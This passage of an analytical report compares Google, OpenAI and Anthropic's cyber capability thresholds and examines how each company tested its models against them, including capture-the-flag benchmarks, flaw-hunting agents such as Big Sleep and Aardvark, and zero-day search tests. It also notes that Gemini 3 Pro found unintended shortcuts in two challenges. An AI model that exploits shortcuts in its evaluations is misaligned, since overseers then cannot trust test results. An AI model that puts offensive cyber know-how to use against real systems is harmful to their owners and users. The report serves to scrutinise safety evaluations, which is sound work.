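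The December wording does not match the framework. Its part about exploits is narrower, because it requires a zero-day, a remote attack and a well-defended target, and the framework's sentence on vulnerabilities requires none of these. A model that exploits old flaws in neglected systems could reach High under the framework but not meet this part of the December wording. The part about intrusions is broader, because "meaningfully assist" could cover a model that helps a skilled team stay hidden in a power company's network, while both of the framework's examples involve automation.

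The two texts may differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because the framework introduces its examples with "including", so OpenAI could count other ways of removing a bottleneck. But OpenAI presented the December wording as what High means, not as an amendment, and a reader checking a verdict of "below High" has two tests to choose from.

#### Critical

Zero-days appear in OpenAI's framework at the Critical level. A model equipped with tools reaches this level if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

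Nearly every word in the first route excludes something that a showcase might contain:

- "functional" excludes a crash or a theoretical weakness
- "all severity levels" excludes a model that manages only minor exploits
- "many" excludes a single triumph
- "hardened" and "critical" exclude a neglected open-source library that nothing important depends on
- "without human intervention" excludes a search in which experts pick the target and confirm that the flaw is exploitable

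The 2024 SQLite discovery does not meet most of these criteria, because it was a single flaw with no published exploit and involved a good deal of human work.

Still, OpenAI has made Critical easier to reach. In 2023 a model had to produce exploits "across all software projects", which, taken literally, might be impossible for any model. The 2025 wording changed this to "many" critical systems, a demanding standard that a model could meet. OpenAI repeated that wording almost exactly in its August 2026 notice on Astra, but left out the phrase about the model being equipped with tools.

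OpenAI also uses harm differently from Google. Its framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far more concrete than anything in Google's framework. OpenAI uses this definition to decide which kinds of risk to track, but it defines its two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, by what the model can do. Assessors can therefore declare that a model has reached Critical without first predicting harm on that scale.

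Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs strong safeguards before release and tighter security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This stricter requirement gives OpenAI more reason to want strong evidence before it labels a model Critical, and outsiders more reason to look closely at how it interprets words such as "many".

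### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The changelog in the July 2026 edition lists nine versions since 2023, and no entry records a formal cyber threshold.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 came closest to a cyber threshold that finding a flaw could meet. It set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research, but listed "Cyber Operations" separately, among capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. The entry covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and one of its examples was "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". An attacker uses the exploits in a chain one after another, each to get past a different protection.

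So flaw-finding appears in Anthropic's text more plainly than in Google's. A model that discovered such chains would have shown the ability Anthropic was worried about, but no particular safeguard would have followed automatically. Anthropic promised these things instead:

- to consult cyber experts on how models might help attackers and defenders
- to consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing strong models in phases
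- to test models before or after release
- to document any important results, with updates about every six months

Anthropic intended to work out the threshold and the safeguards in a later version of the policy. Its reason was that, by the time a model had these abilities, evidence might show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, has a table of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The table has no row for cyber, and the policy no longer has the separate list. The July edition, version 3.4, has no cyber row either.

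The rewritten policy replaces fixed safeguards for each level with a promise of regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The reports must cover at least the threats in the table. Anthropic may also discuss cyberattacks, but the policy does not require this.

Anthropic covers cyber in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and mitigates "cyber offense". It wrote the framework to meet a legal requirement that large AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI has also published a separate compliance document. The GovAI commentary on Google's framework considers splitting frameworks in this way unnecessary and tentatively welcomes the fact that Google has not done so.

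Anthropic could not have reported that Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview was above or below a cyber threshold in this policy, because the policy had none when either model was showcased. Anthropic's updates page (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 was out by 10 February 2026, while cyber was still on the list for investigation. The rewritten policy was in force when Anthropic publicised the flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview in April.

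### The definitions side by side

The table sets out each definition by its parts. "Open" means that the company does not specify that part.

| Definition | Attacker | Task | Target | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google 1.0, autonomy | Open | Opportunistic attacks | Weakly defended organisations | Full | Open |
| Google 1.0, enablement | Amateur | Sophisticated attacks | Infrastructure, as an example | Open | Severe attacks |
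| Google 2.0, autonomy | Open | Complete attacks at drastically lower cost | Weakly defended organisations | Full, as an example | Open |
| Google 2.0, uplift | Fairly well-resourced group | High-impact attacks at a tenth of the cost | Critical businesses, governments, infrastructure | Open | High-impact attacks |
| Google 3.0 and 3.1 | Open | Help with high-impact attacks | Open | Open | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
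| OpenAI High | Open | Remove bottlenecks to scaling operations | Reasonably hardened, for complete operations | Automated, in both examples | Not a condition |
| OpenAI Critical | Open | Many zero-day exploits, or new kinds of attack | Hardened systems | No human help, or only a general goal | Not a condition |
| Anthropic's 2025 list | Open | Enhance or automate attacks, including zero-day chains | Open | Open | Destructive attacks |

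For Google's 2.0 uplift level, the attacker and target come from the explanation beside the threshold, not from the definition itself.

A showcase usually presents a flaw the model found, sometimes a working exploit, and very rarely a completed intrusion, in which the model broke into a system. The next table shows how much one example of each would prove.

| Definition | Found flaw | Working exploit | Completed intrusion |
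|---|---|---|---|
| Google 1.0 and 2.0, autonomy | Almost nothing | One stage of an attack | A good deal, if the model did it alone or very cheaply |
| Google 1.0, enablement | Nothing about amateurs | Something, if an amateur obtained it | A good deal, if an amateur led a severe attack |
| Google 2.0, uplift | One cost may fall | Two costs may fall | A figure for the total cost of one attack |
| Google 3.0 and 3.1 | One input to an estimate | A stronger input | Harm is possible, but not how much more to expect |
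| OpenAI High | Half of one route | One instance of that route, if automated | One instance of the other route, if the target was reasonably hardened |
| OpenAI Critical | A first step on one system | One system of the "many" | One instance of the second route, if the method was new |
| Anthropic's 2025 list | Relevant, especially as part of a chain | Directly relevant | Directly relevant, but no line to cross |

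The evidence grows stronger from left to right for every definition, but at different rates. A large collection of working zero-day exploits against critical systems could be enough to show that a model meets OpenAI's definition, provided the model produced them without help. Outsiders could in principle count the exploits and judge whether the targets are critical.

Google has not named zero-days in any of its cyber definitions, so the same collection of exploits would affect its verdict only through an estimate of the harm attackers would do with them. Google could accept that every exploit worked and still conclude that the model was below the CCL, perhaps because it expected defenders to fix the flaws first. That conclusion might be right, but nobody could confirm it by examining the exploits.

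Not every threshold requires finding a flaw, either. A model could reach OpenAI's High level without finding any if it repeatedly broke into well-defended companies with stolen passwords, carrying out each attack from start to finish without help.

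## How did Google test its models against its cyber threshold?

Google gave its models simulated hacking exercises, and its specialists used the results to judge how much each model would help with a serious attack. None of the tests that Google ran and described up to February 2026 required a model to find an unknown flaw in real software, as Big Sleep does, so the verdicts rest on evidence about other skills. By October 2026 the models had caught up with Google's hardest exercises, and the company could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the cyber CCL.

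### No verdict for the SQLite model

No verdict clearly corresponds to the 2024 SQLite find. Big Sleep was running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had published its framework but was still preparing to apply it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes 1.5 Pro's scores on hacking exercises but gives CCL verdicts only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also tested Gemini 2.0 and used the results to predict that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Comparing the SQLite find with a "not reached" verdict therefore means comparing an older model's success with a newer model's assessment. If anything, this makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because the newer model was stronger.

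Google noted in the same card that 1.5 Pro's performance had risen significantly since the first published figures, probably because of further training and a better scaffold.

Google had once tested its models on a task closer to finding flaws. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes their accuracy at identifying vulnerabilities in the source code of individual functions as "notably low". Less than a year later, Big Sleep, an agent built on a successor model, found the SQLite flaw. The two tasks were quite different, because Big Sleep could run the program, watch it crash and try again.

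A footnote in the 2025 card also affects how the SQLite find should count. Google then measured cyber uplift against an attacker who already had "2024 AI technology and tooling". Taken literally, this means that only improvements on what AI could do in 2024 counted as uplift, so Big Sleep's search of SQLite would not have counted. An assessor might object that outside attackers never had Big Sleep. The question no longer applied after September 2025, when Google began comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

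### What each stage of an attack costs

Google's assessors used cost to link a model's skills to the damage an attacker could do. The method came from a 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues, who argued that the main danger was a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that only well-resourced groups could previously afford. They included vulnerability research and exploit development among those stages, and noted that finding a zero-day can take an expert months.

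They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose a representative "basket" of seven attack types, including phishing, malware and attacks that use a zero-day. They then looked for the stages of these attacks that cost the most.

The researchers picked 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat them, assuming the attacker was as skilled as a median cyber expert at Google and had no AI. They gave a range of working days and expenses for each of the seven stages of the kill chain. The researchers converted the working days to money using a salary of $500,000, and called any stage that made up at least a tenth of the total cost a bottleneck.

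| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36 per cent | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19 per cent | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18 per cent | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10 per cent | 4 |
| Delivery | 8 per cent | 4 |
| Command and control | 6 per cent | 3 |
| Installation | 3 per cent | 2 |

Weaponization took the largest share of the cost, averaging about $207,000, or roughly five months of one expert's time. The figures don't list the cost of finding the flaw separately, so they don't show how much of the 36 per cent an agent like Big Sleep could save.

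The estimates are also fragile. Each came from one or two Google employees, although a second expert commented on every estimate made by just one person. A single attack could also change an average substantially. Excluding SolarWinds lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

### From a cheaper stage to a cheaper attack

The saving on a whole attack is the sum of the savings at each stage. Each stage's saving is its share of the total cost multiplied by the fraction of that stage the model eliminates. In a hypothetical attack that costs 100 units, finding a flaw and turning it into a weapon takes 20. If AI removes 90 per cent of that work, the attacker saves 18 units, so the whole attack becomes only 18 per cent cheaper.

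With the survey's average of 36 per cent for weaponization, the same model would save about 32 per cent. A mediocre model that halved the cost of every stage would save 50 per cent. Both fall well short of the tenfold reduction that Google's threshold required until September 2025.

The best argument for Google's approach is that adding up the stages keeps assessors from treating one impressive skill as a complete attack. But there are two reasons to think the approach understates the danger.

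One limitation of the basket is that it consists of past attacks, from a time when zero-days were expensive. Attackers who could get zero-days cheaply would presumably switch to attacks that rely on them, and the basket would miss part of what they gained. Inflation statistics have the same problem when the price of one good collapses, because shoppers buy more of it than the old basket assumes. Rodriguez and colleagues expected attackers to adapt and planned to keep updating the basket.

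The other concerns skill. A median Google expert can write an exploit, given time, so a model that writes one saves that expert some months. A criminal group with nobody who can write exploits could not carry out the attack without the model, and a percentage saving calculated for an expert doesn't capture this.

### The key skills benchmark

Rodriguez and colleagues took their exercises from Pattern Labs, an outside company that had kept them private, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Google calls the resulting test its "key skills" benchmark. It covers four areas:

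- reconnaissance, meaning finding information and applying it to an attack
- tool development, meaning writing software for hacking
- tool usage, meaning using existing software for routine steps
- operational security, meaning staying hidden during and after an attack

The first version of the test had 50 capture-the-flag challenges. Two were warm-ups that checked whether the model could follow instructions, 8 were easy, 28 were medium and 12 were hard. Some of Google's later documents give the total as 48, probably because they leave out the warm-ups. Google rated the hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional. Each challenge tested a single difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

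The second version, which Google introduced with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, had 13 harder challenges, each a whole attack. A model might have to explore a network, exploit a flaw to get in, map what was inside and exploit another flaw to go further. Together, the challenges covered all seven attack types in the basket.

#### One success is enough

Google DeepMind gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule heavily favours the model. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts at a challenge has about an 18 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 78 per cent chance in 75 attempts, the number Gemini 3 Pro had.

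Generous scoring makes sense in a safety test because missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating one. An attacker can also try many times, at least where failed attempts don't raise an alarm. But the scores are poor evidence of reliability, since a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

#### From flags to costs

Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious measure than the number of challenges a model solved. Their "cost differential score" would combine how long the model took compared with a person, how often it succeeded, how much expertise its user needed and whether it could repeat the task on many targets.

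In its reports on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Google published the number of challenges solved and a verdict, but no estimate of the saving. Its cyber specialists reached the verdict by reviewing the results. They may have judged well, but an outsider who accepts every score still can't check how they got from "11 challenges solved" to "not enough uplift".

### Did Google test for unknown flaws?

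One type of exercise in the paper by Rodriguez and colleagues did require the model to find and exploit a vulnerability in a single service or machine without help. The test designers knew the flaw was there, because the model needed it to reach the flag. A researcher searching SQLite's code doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find, and may spend weeks on a part of the program that contains no serious mistake.

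Outside tests came a little closer to real vulnerability discovery. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, lists vulnerability discovery among the skills that external groups examined. The testers planted realistic vulnerabilities in simulated company networks, so they too already knew about the flaws. They found the model capable and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that had found the SQLite flaw. Google published no scores from this work.

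There are practical reasons to leave real zero-days out of a benchmark. Testers don't know in advance which flaws the code contains, so if a model finds nothing, they can't tell whether it failed or the code was sound. Every success also leaves them with an undisclosed, exploitable flaw that somebody has to report and fix. Testers could avoid many of these problems by using old versions of real programs whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended.

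Rodriguez and colleagues at Google thought that AI evaluations already focused enough on exploiting vulnerabilities and too little on reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a hacked system. Their first results supported this view, as Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 40 per cent of the time at operational security but only about 6 per cent of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities.

That 6 per cent is hard to reconcile with Big Sleep, which had found the SQLite flaw four months earlier using an older model. The setup probably explains much of the difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 turns per challenge and could run one command per turn, while Big Sleep had Naptime's richer tools and a promising place to search. The paper cites Naptime as an example of a more complex scaffold.

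Google therefore knew about both the skill and the tools that elicited it. Popa and Flynn, who co-wrote the paper, introduced the code-repair agent CodeMender the same year. The company could have measured how many real flaws each model found per thousand dollars of computing, and how that number changed from one model to the next. This measure would have suited the cost model, because Rodriguez and colleagues had identified finding zero-days as one of the bottlenecks.

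### Scores and verdicts, 2025 to 2026

| Date | Model | Result on the key skills benchmark | Cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1 of 12 hard challenges | No verdict in the paper |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March and May versions | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Not reached |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 6 of 12 hard challenges | Not reached |
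| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 4 of 12 hard challenges, some of them revised | Not reached |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 end-to-end challenges | Not reached |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores published | Not reached |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 12 end-to-end scenarios | Cannot rule out |

Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored 4 out of 12, which was enough to cross the alert threshold, and later scored 6. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

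The scores are not strictly comparable because the test conditions changed between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that Google had made a few of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder, which lowered the scores of older models. Deep Think's 4 out of 12 was therefore an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it looked like a fall. Google later gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt than its predecessors, as well as web search and other new tools, and acknowledged that this ruled out a strict comparison. Some of the rise from 6 to 11 may reflect better elicitation.

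#### How Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the line

In mid-2025, Google justified its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro by noting that the model still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which Google called the "most representative of real-world scenarios". By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved all but one of them. It found an unintended shortcut in two, but Google counted both as solved because its specialists thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

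Google could no longer use the old justification, so it relied on the 13 new challenges. It called the results preliminary and said it hoped to publish more about them later.

Google says it had expected the old challenges to become inadequate and had commissioned harder ones in advance. A sceptic will see a company replacing a test as soon as its model passed, but a competent tester would plan ahead in this way, and a test of single tasks can't establish that a model could manage a whole attack. Outside testers gave Google's verdict some support. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones.

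But between July and November, Google had replaced the tenfold cost reduction with a test of expected harm, introduced a new decisive set of challenges and given the model better tools. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the threshold in force when Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The question deserved a direct answer, because Gemini 3 Pro had solved almost every exercise that Google then considered realistic.

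#### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reported stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro's. The model was above the alert threshold but still short of the uplift required for the CCL. Google gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had begun to solve the end-to-end challenges.

According to the card, Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which uses much more computing, and found that it performed considerably worse once the cost of running it was included. Google was evidently weighing the cost of computing against the labour that a model saves, which is consistent with the cost model. It also means that a verdict can become outdated because models get cheaper to run, even if they gain no new abilities.

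### What 0 of 13 can exclude

Gemini 3 Pro's failure on the end-to-end challenges was the main published evidence that it remained below the CCL, so that conclusion depends largely on how strong that evidence is.

If Google had drawn its 13 challenges at random from all the attacks it cared about, a model that could solve a share *p* of those attacks would have a (1 − *p*)¹³ chance of failing all 13. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.21. By the usual statistical standard, a score of zero would therefore be compatible with a model that could solve up to about 21 per cent of such attacks.

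Even the 21 per cent is only a guide, because Google did not draw the challenges at random. It developed them with an outside company to be harder than the first set. If they were also harder than typical real attacks, the model's true success rate could be higher than the calculation allows. The true rate could also be lower, because real networks have defenders who respond and a simulation may not.

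The result for each challenge is similarly uncertain. If Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each new challenge, a model with a 4 per cent chance of success per attempt would still fail all 75 about one time in 20. A 4 per cent success rate might be enough for a criminal group that could attack hundreds of companies automatically.

A more serious difficulty is that the score counts only complete attacks. Suppose an attack has four stages that take equal labour, and a model can complete three but always gets stuck on the fourth. The model scores zero, even though a human attacker could let it do those three stages and do only the last one. That would cut the labour by 75 per cent, which the cost model would count as a large saving.

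Google had recognised a version of this problem earlier in 2025. It used an older set of exercises to rule out full automation, but said they could not rule out uplift, because a model might still speed people up in stages the exercises left out. The 13 new challenges simulated whole attacks of all seven types, which should have narrowed that gap, but they did not account for an attacker who takes over where the model gets stuck. Google published only Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero, though its specialists may have looked at how far the model got in each attack.

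The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably carry out professional attacks alone with the scaffold Google gave it. It is much weaker evidence of how much the model would have reduced a skilled team's costs, which is what Google set out to estimate. It has almost no bearing on whether the model could find a new flaw in a browser or a database.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's models improved on that zero in less than a year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported that Argon had solved all 12 of the company's end-to-end scenarios, compared with five for the previous generation. Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL. Kovacs reported that the model went first to vetted defenders.

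These 12 simulated attacks are different from the 12 hard challenges in the older test, each of which covered a single task. Gemini 3 Pro had earlier failed all 13 end-to-end challenges it was given. If Google simply dropped one of those 13, its models went from solving none to solving all of the remaining 12 in 11 months. If it wrote new scenarios, a change in difficulty could explain some of the improvement. The safer comparison is between Argon, which solved all 12, and the previous generation, which solved five, because Google presented those results together.

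Because Argon got a perfect score, the earlier calculation gives a lower limit instead of an upper one. If the scenarios were a random sample, a model that could solve less than about 78 per cent of such attacks would be unlikely to solve them all. The same doubts about sampling apply.

A perfect score doesn't prove that Argon reached the CCL, because no simulation can show how much harm would follow. But Google's main reason for deciding that earlier models had not reached the CCL was that they could not complete the exercises, and so were unlikely to give enough help with a real attack. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that completes all of them, so "cannot rule out" is the natural conclusion.

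The Argon report could give an intermediate verdict on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not on cyber, because Google has no tracked level for cyber.

Google also faces the same problem as in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the first set of challenges. A model stronger than Argon can't score more than 12 out of 12, so these scenarios can no longer measure progress. Other testers had already run into the same limit. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted an executive named Slater, whose company had decided by the end of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". The company sells continuous security testing, so it had a commercial reason to find free benchmarks inadequate, but Google's models outgrew its private challenges almost as quickly.

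Slater wanted the next tests to use realistic systems and to measure how much effort and money a long attack takes. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measuring much the same thing. The best score on Google's hard challenges was still 1 out of 12 at that time.

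## Did OpenAI's flaw-hunting agent agree with its safety verdicts?

Aardvark, OpenAI's flaw-hunting agent, ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI judged to be below its High threshold. Nothing OpenAI published about Aardvark in 2025 contradicts that verdict, but it disclosed too little about the flaws the agent found for outsiders to detect a contradiction. It also did not cite those flaws as evidence in that year's verdicts. By September 2026 this had changed, and zero-days that Astra had found and exploited were central to OpenAI's decision to classify that model as Critical.

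### How Aardvark works

Aardvark monitors a software project and looks for flaws as developers change the code. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes four steps:

1. Analysis. Aardvark reads the whole project and writes a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect and how its design is meant to do so.
2. Commit scanning. It checks each new change against the threat model and the rest of the code. When a project first joins, Aardvark also goes through the old changes.
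3. Validation. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no damage.
4. Patching. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes a fix, Aardvark scans it, and a person reviews it.

Big Sleep's 2024 search of SQLite used past code changes as clues to similar mistakes elsewhere. Aardvark mainly checks whether a change itself introduced a mistake, and it does not rely on fuzzing.

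By its launch in October 2025, Aardvark had been running for several months on code from OpenAI and outside partners. OpenAI has since renamed it Codex Security and trained specialised cyber models.

### What Aardvark's figures leave out

OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92 per cent of the flaws in a set of "golden" repositories, which contained known flaws and flaws that testers had planted. OpenAI did not say how many repositories or flaws the test included, or how many of the flaws were planted. This matters because GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of the known flaws, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones.

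The 92 per cent figure also doesn't measure false reports. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 per cent of commits introduce bugs, so 10,000 commits would contain about 120 bad ones. If Aardvark caught 92 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 9,880 good commits, it would produce about 110 correct reports and 99 false ones. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent, more than four-fifths of its reports would be false. The sandbox step should remove many of these, but OpenAI did not publish the false-report rate after that step.

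The other figure was ten CVEs, for flaws Aardvark found in open-source projects. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the projects, rate the flaws' severity or give the cost of finding them. The flaws could matter a great deal to an attacker or hardly at all, depending on how serious they are and how widely the affected software is used.

These gaps make it hard to compare Aardvark with the High threshold, which a model can reach by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks. Aardvark automated much of the discovery. Triggering a flaw in a sandbox is a step towards exploiting it, but OpenAI did not report that Aardvark had built a working attack.

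### The verdict on GPT-5

OpenAI's verdicts rose from below High to Critical in 13 months.

| Date | Model | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

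The first of these came less than three months before the Aardvark announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives three kinds of evidence that the GPT-5 models were below High.

OpenAI first tested the models on more than 100 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, ranging from high-school to professional level. They did about as well as earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI then tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the five without hints in 30 attempts at each. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of the easier ones twice. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because it tended to work for longer, which suggests that the larger model could do more than its score showed.

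The third test came from Pattern Labs, which had supplied Google's exercises. Gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help and did not "enable the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

That conclusion seems to conflict with the record of Aardvark, an agent that was finding real flaws with the same family of models. The difference is partly because Pattern Labs judged discovery and exploitation together. Pattern Labs also gave the model 50 turns per challenge, while Aardvark could work through an entire project and keep going. OpenAI warned that its results were probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold could raise them substantially.

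An outside experiment supports that warning. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions and described the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. It finished 25th in one of the year's hardest competitions, ahead of 93 per cent of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on the company's own CTF challenges. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the challenges were different and a competition rank depends on who else enters. Still, a reader who saw only the 27 per cent score would probably not have expected GPT-5 to place 25th.

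### From 27 to 76 per cent

By November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 per cent on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges. Much of the improvement came from compaction, a technique that lets a model continue a long task after filling its working memory. Hacking produces long logs that fill this memory quickly, so a model without compaction may have to stop before it has tried enough approaches.

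If both percentages count success within 12 attempts, as the CTF scores in OpenAI's system cards do, they can make a model look more reliable than it is, as Google's scores can. If every challenge were equally hard, a model with an 11 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score about 76 per cent, and one with a 2.6 per cent chance would score about 27 per cent.

OpenAI said it kept the new model below High mainly because the model was unreliable. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI now matched a test to each skill. A model had to do well on all three tests to count as High, and even that might not be enough.

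To measure consistency, OpenAI scored the model's single attempts on CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. The model had to probe each application from outside, without its source code or a description of the flaw. It did much better than earlier models but still made too many mistakes for the large-scale operations OpenAI had in mind.

Aardvark works under nearly the opposite conditions, since it reads all the source code and can take its time. None of the tests in the November card required the model to search the source of a real, widely used program for an unknown flaw. OpenAI acknowledged part of this gap and was developing more tests of whether models could discover advanced, operationally critical flaws. The card mentions Aardvark only as an example of OpenAI's work to help defenders. Aardvark's record was available and was relevant to one of the three skills,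 so OpenAI should have explained how much weight, if any, it gave that record.

In the outside test, by contrast, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved none of the 6 hard challenges, while GPT-5 solved one. Irregular had not had time to experiment much with compaction, so it may have missed most of the improvement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, agreed that the model was below High, but asked for harder tests and continued efforts to ensure that outside testers could measure the models' best performance.

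In December OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High cyber capability. It still judged its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below that threshold.

### The first model treated as High

OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the warning level on all three tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

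The improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex was uneven. The two models did equally well on the CTF challenges. On CVE-Bench, where OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, the score rose from 87 to 90 per cent. That is about three more successes in 102 attempts, a gap chance could easily produce. Yet OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was meant to measure consistency.

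The tests on simulated networks are better evidence for the change. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, learn how it worked and break into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex found and exploited a known 2025 flaw by probing the service, without being able to look it up.

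GPT-5.3-Codex did less well in Irregular's tests. It scored 72 per cent on the vulnerability challenges, slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking, although GPT-5.2 Thinking had used a different scaffold. It solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High rating "a conservative deployment posture", which is a fair description because OpenAI had set its warning levels so that a model would trigger safeguards before anyone could prove it dangerous.

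OpenAI still did not use Aardvark to reach its verdict. It listed the agent as a safeguard that it would offer free to selected open-source projects. A month later, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### A flaw hunt enters the verdict

The system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, finally included a search for unknown flaws in real software. In this test, called VulnLMP, OpenAI gave the model the source code of widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, and a scaffold that could pursue many leads at once for days.

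The test also graded the model's findings, counting a crash only as a lead. For stronger credit, the model had to show reproducible evidence that an attacker could gain something, such as being able to read or change memory they shouldn't have access to.

GPT-5.5 found believable memory flaws in well-protected programs and sometimes gained that kind of control, but it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. OpenAI therefore counted the results as important evidence that GPT-5.5 was High and as evidence that it was not Critical.

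OpenAI had made the comparison missing from the 2025 verdicts by testing Aardvark's kind of work on harder targets and stating how the outcome affected each threshold.

Outside testers broadly agreed with the verdict. Irregular thought GPT-5.5 might remove some obstacles for attackers by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Eight months earlier, it had found that GPT-5 could not automate this. Irregular still doubted that GPT-5.5 could stay hidden in a real operation. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the same attack would take an expert 20 hours.

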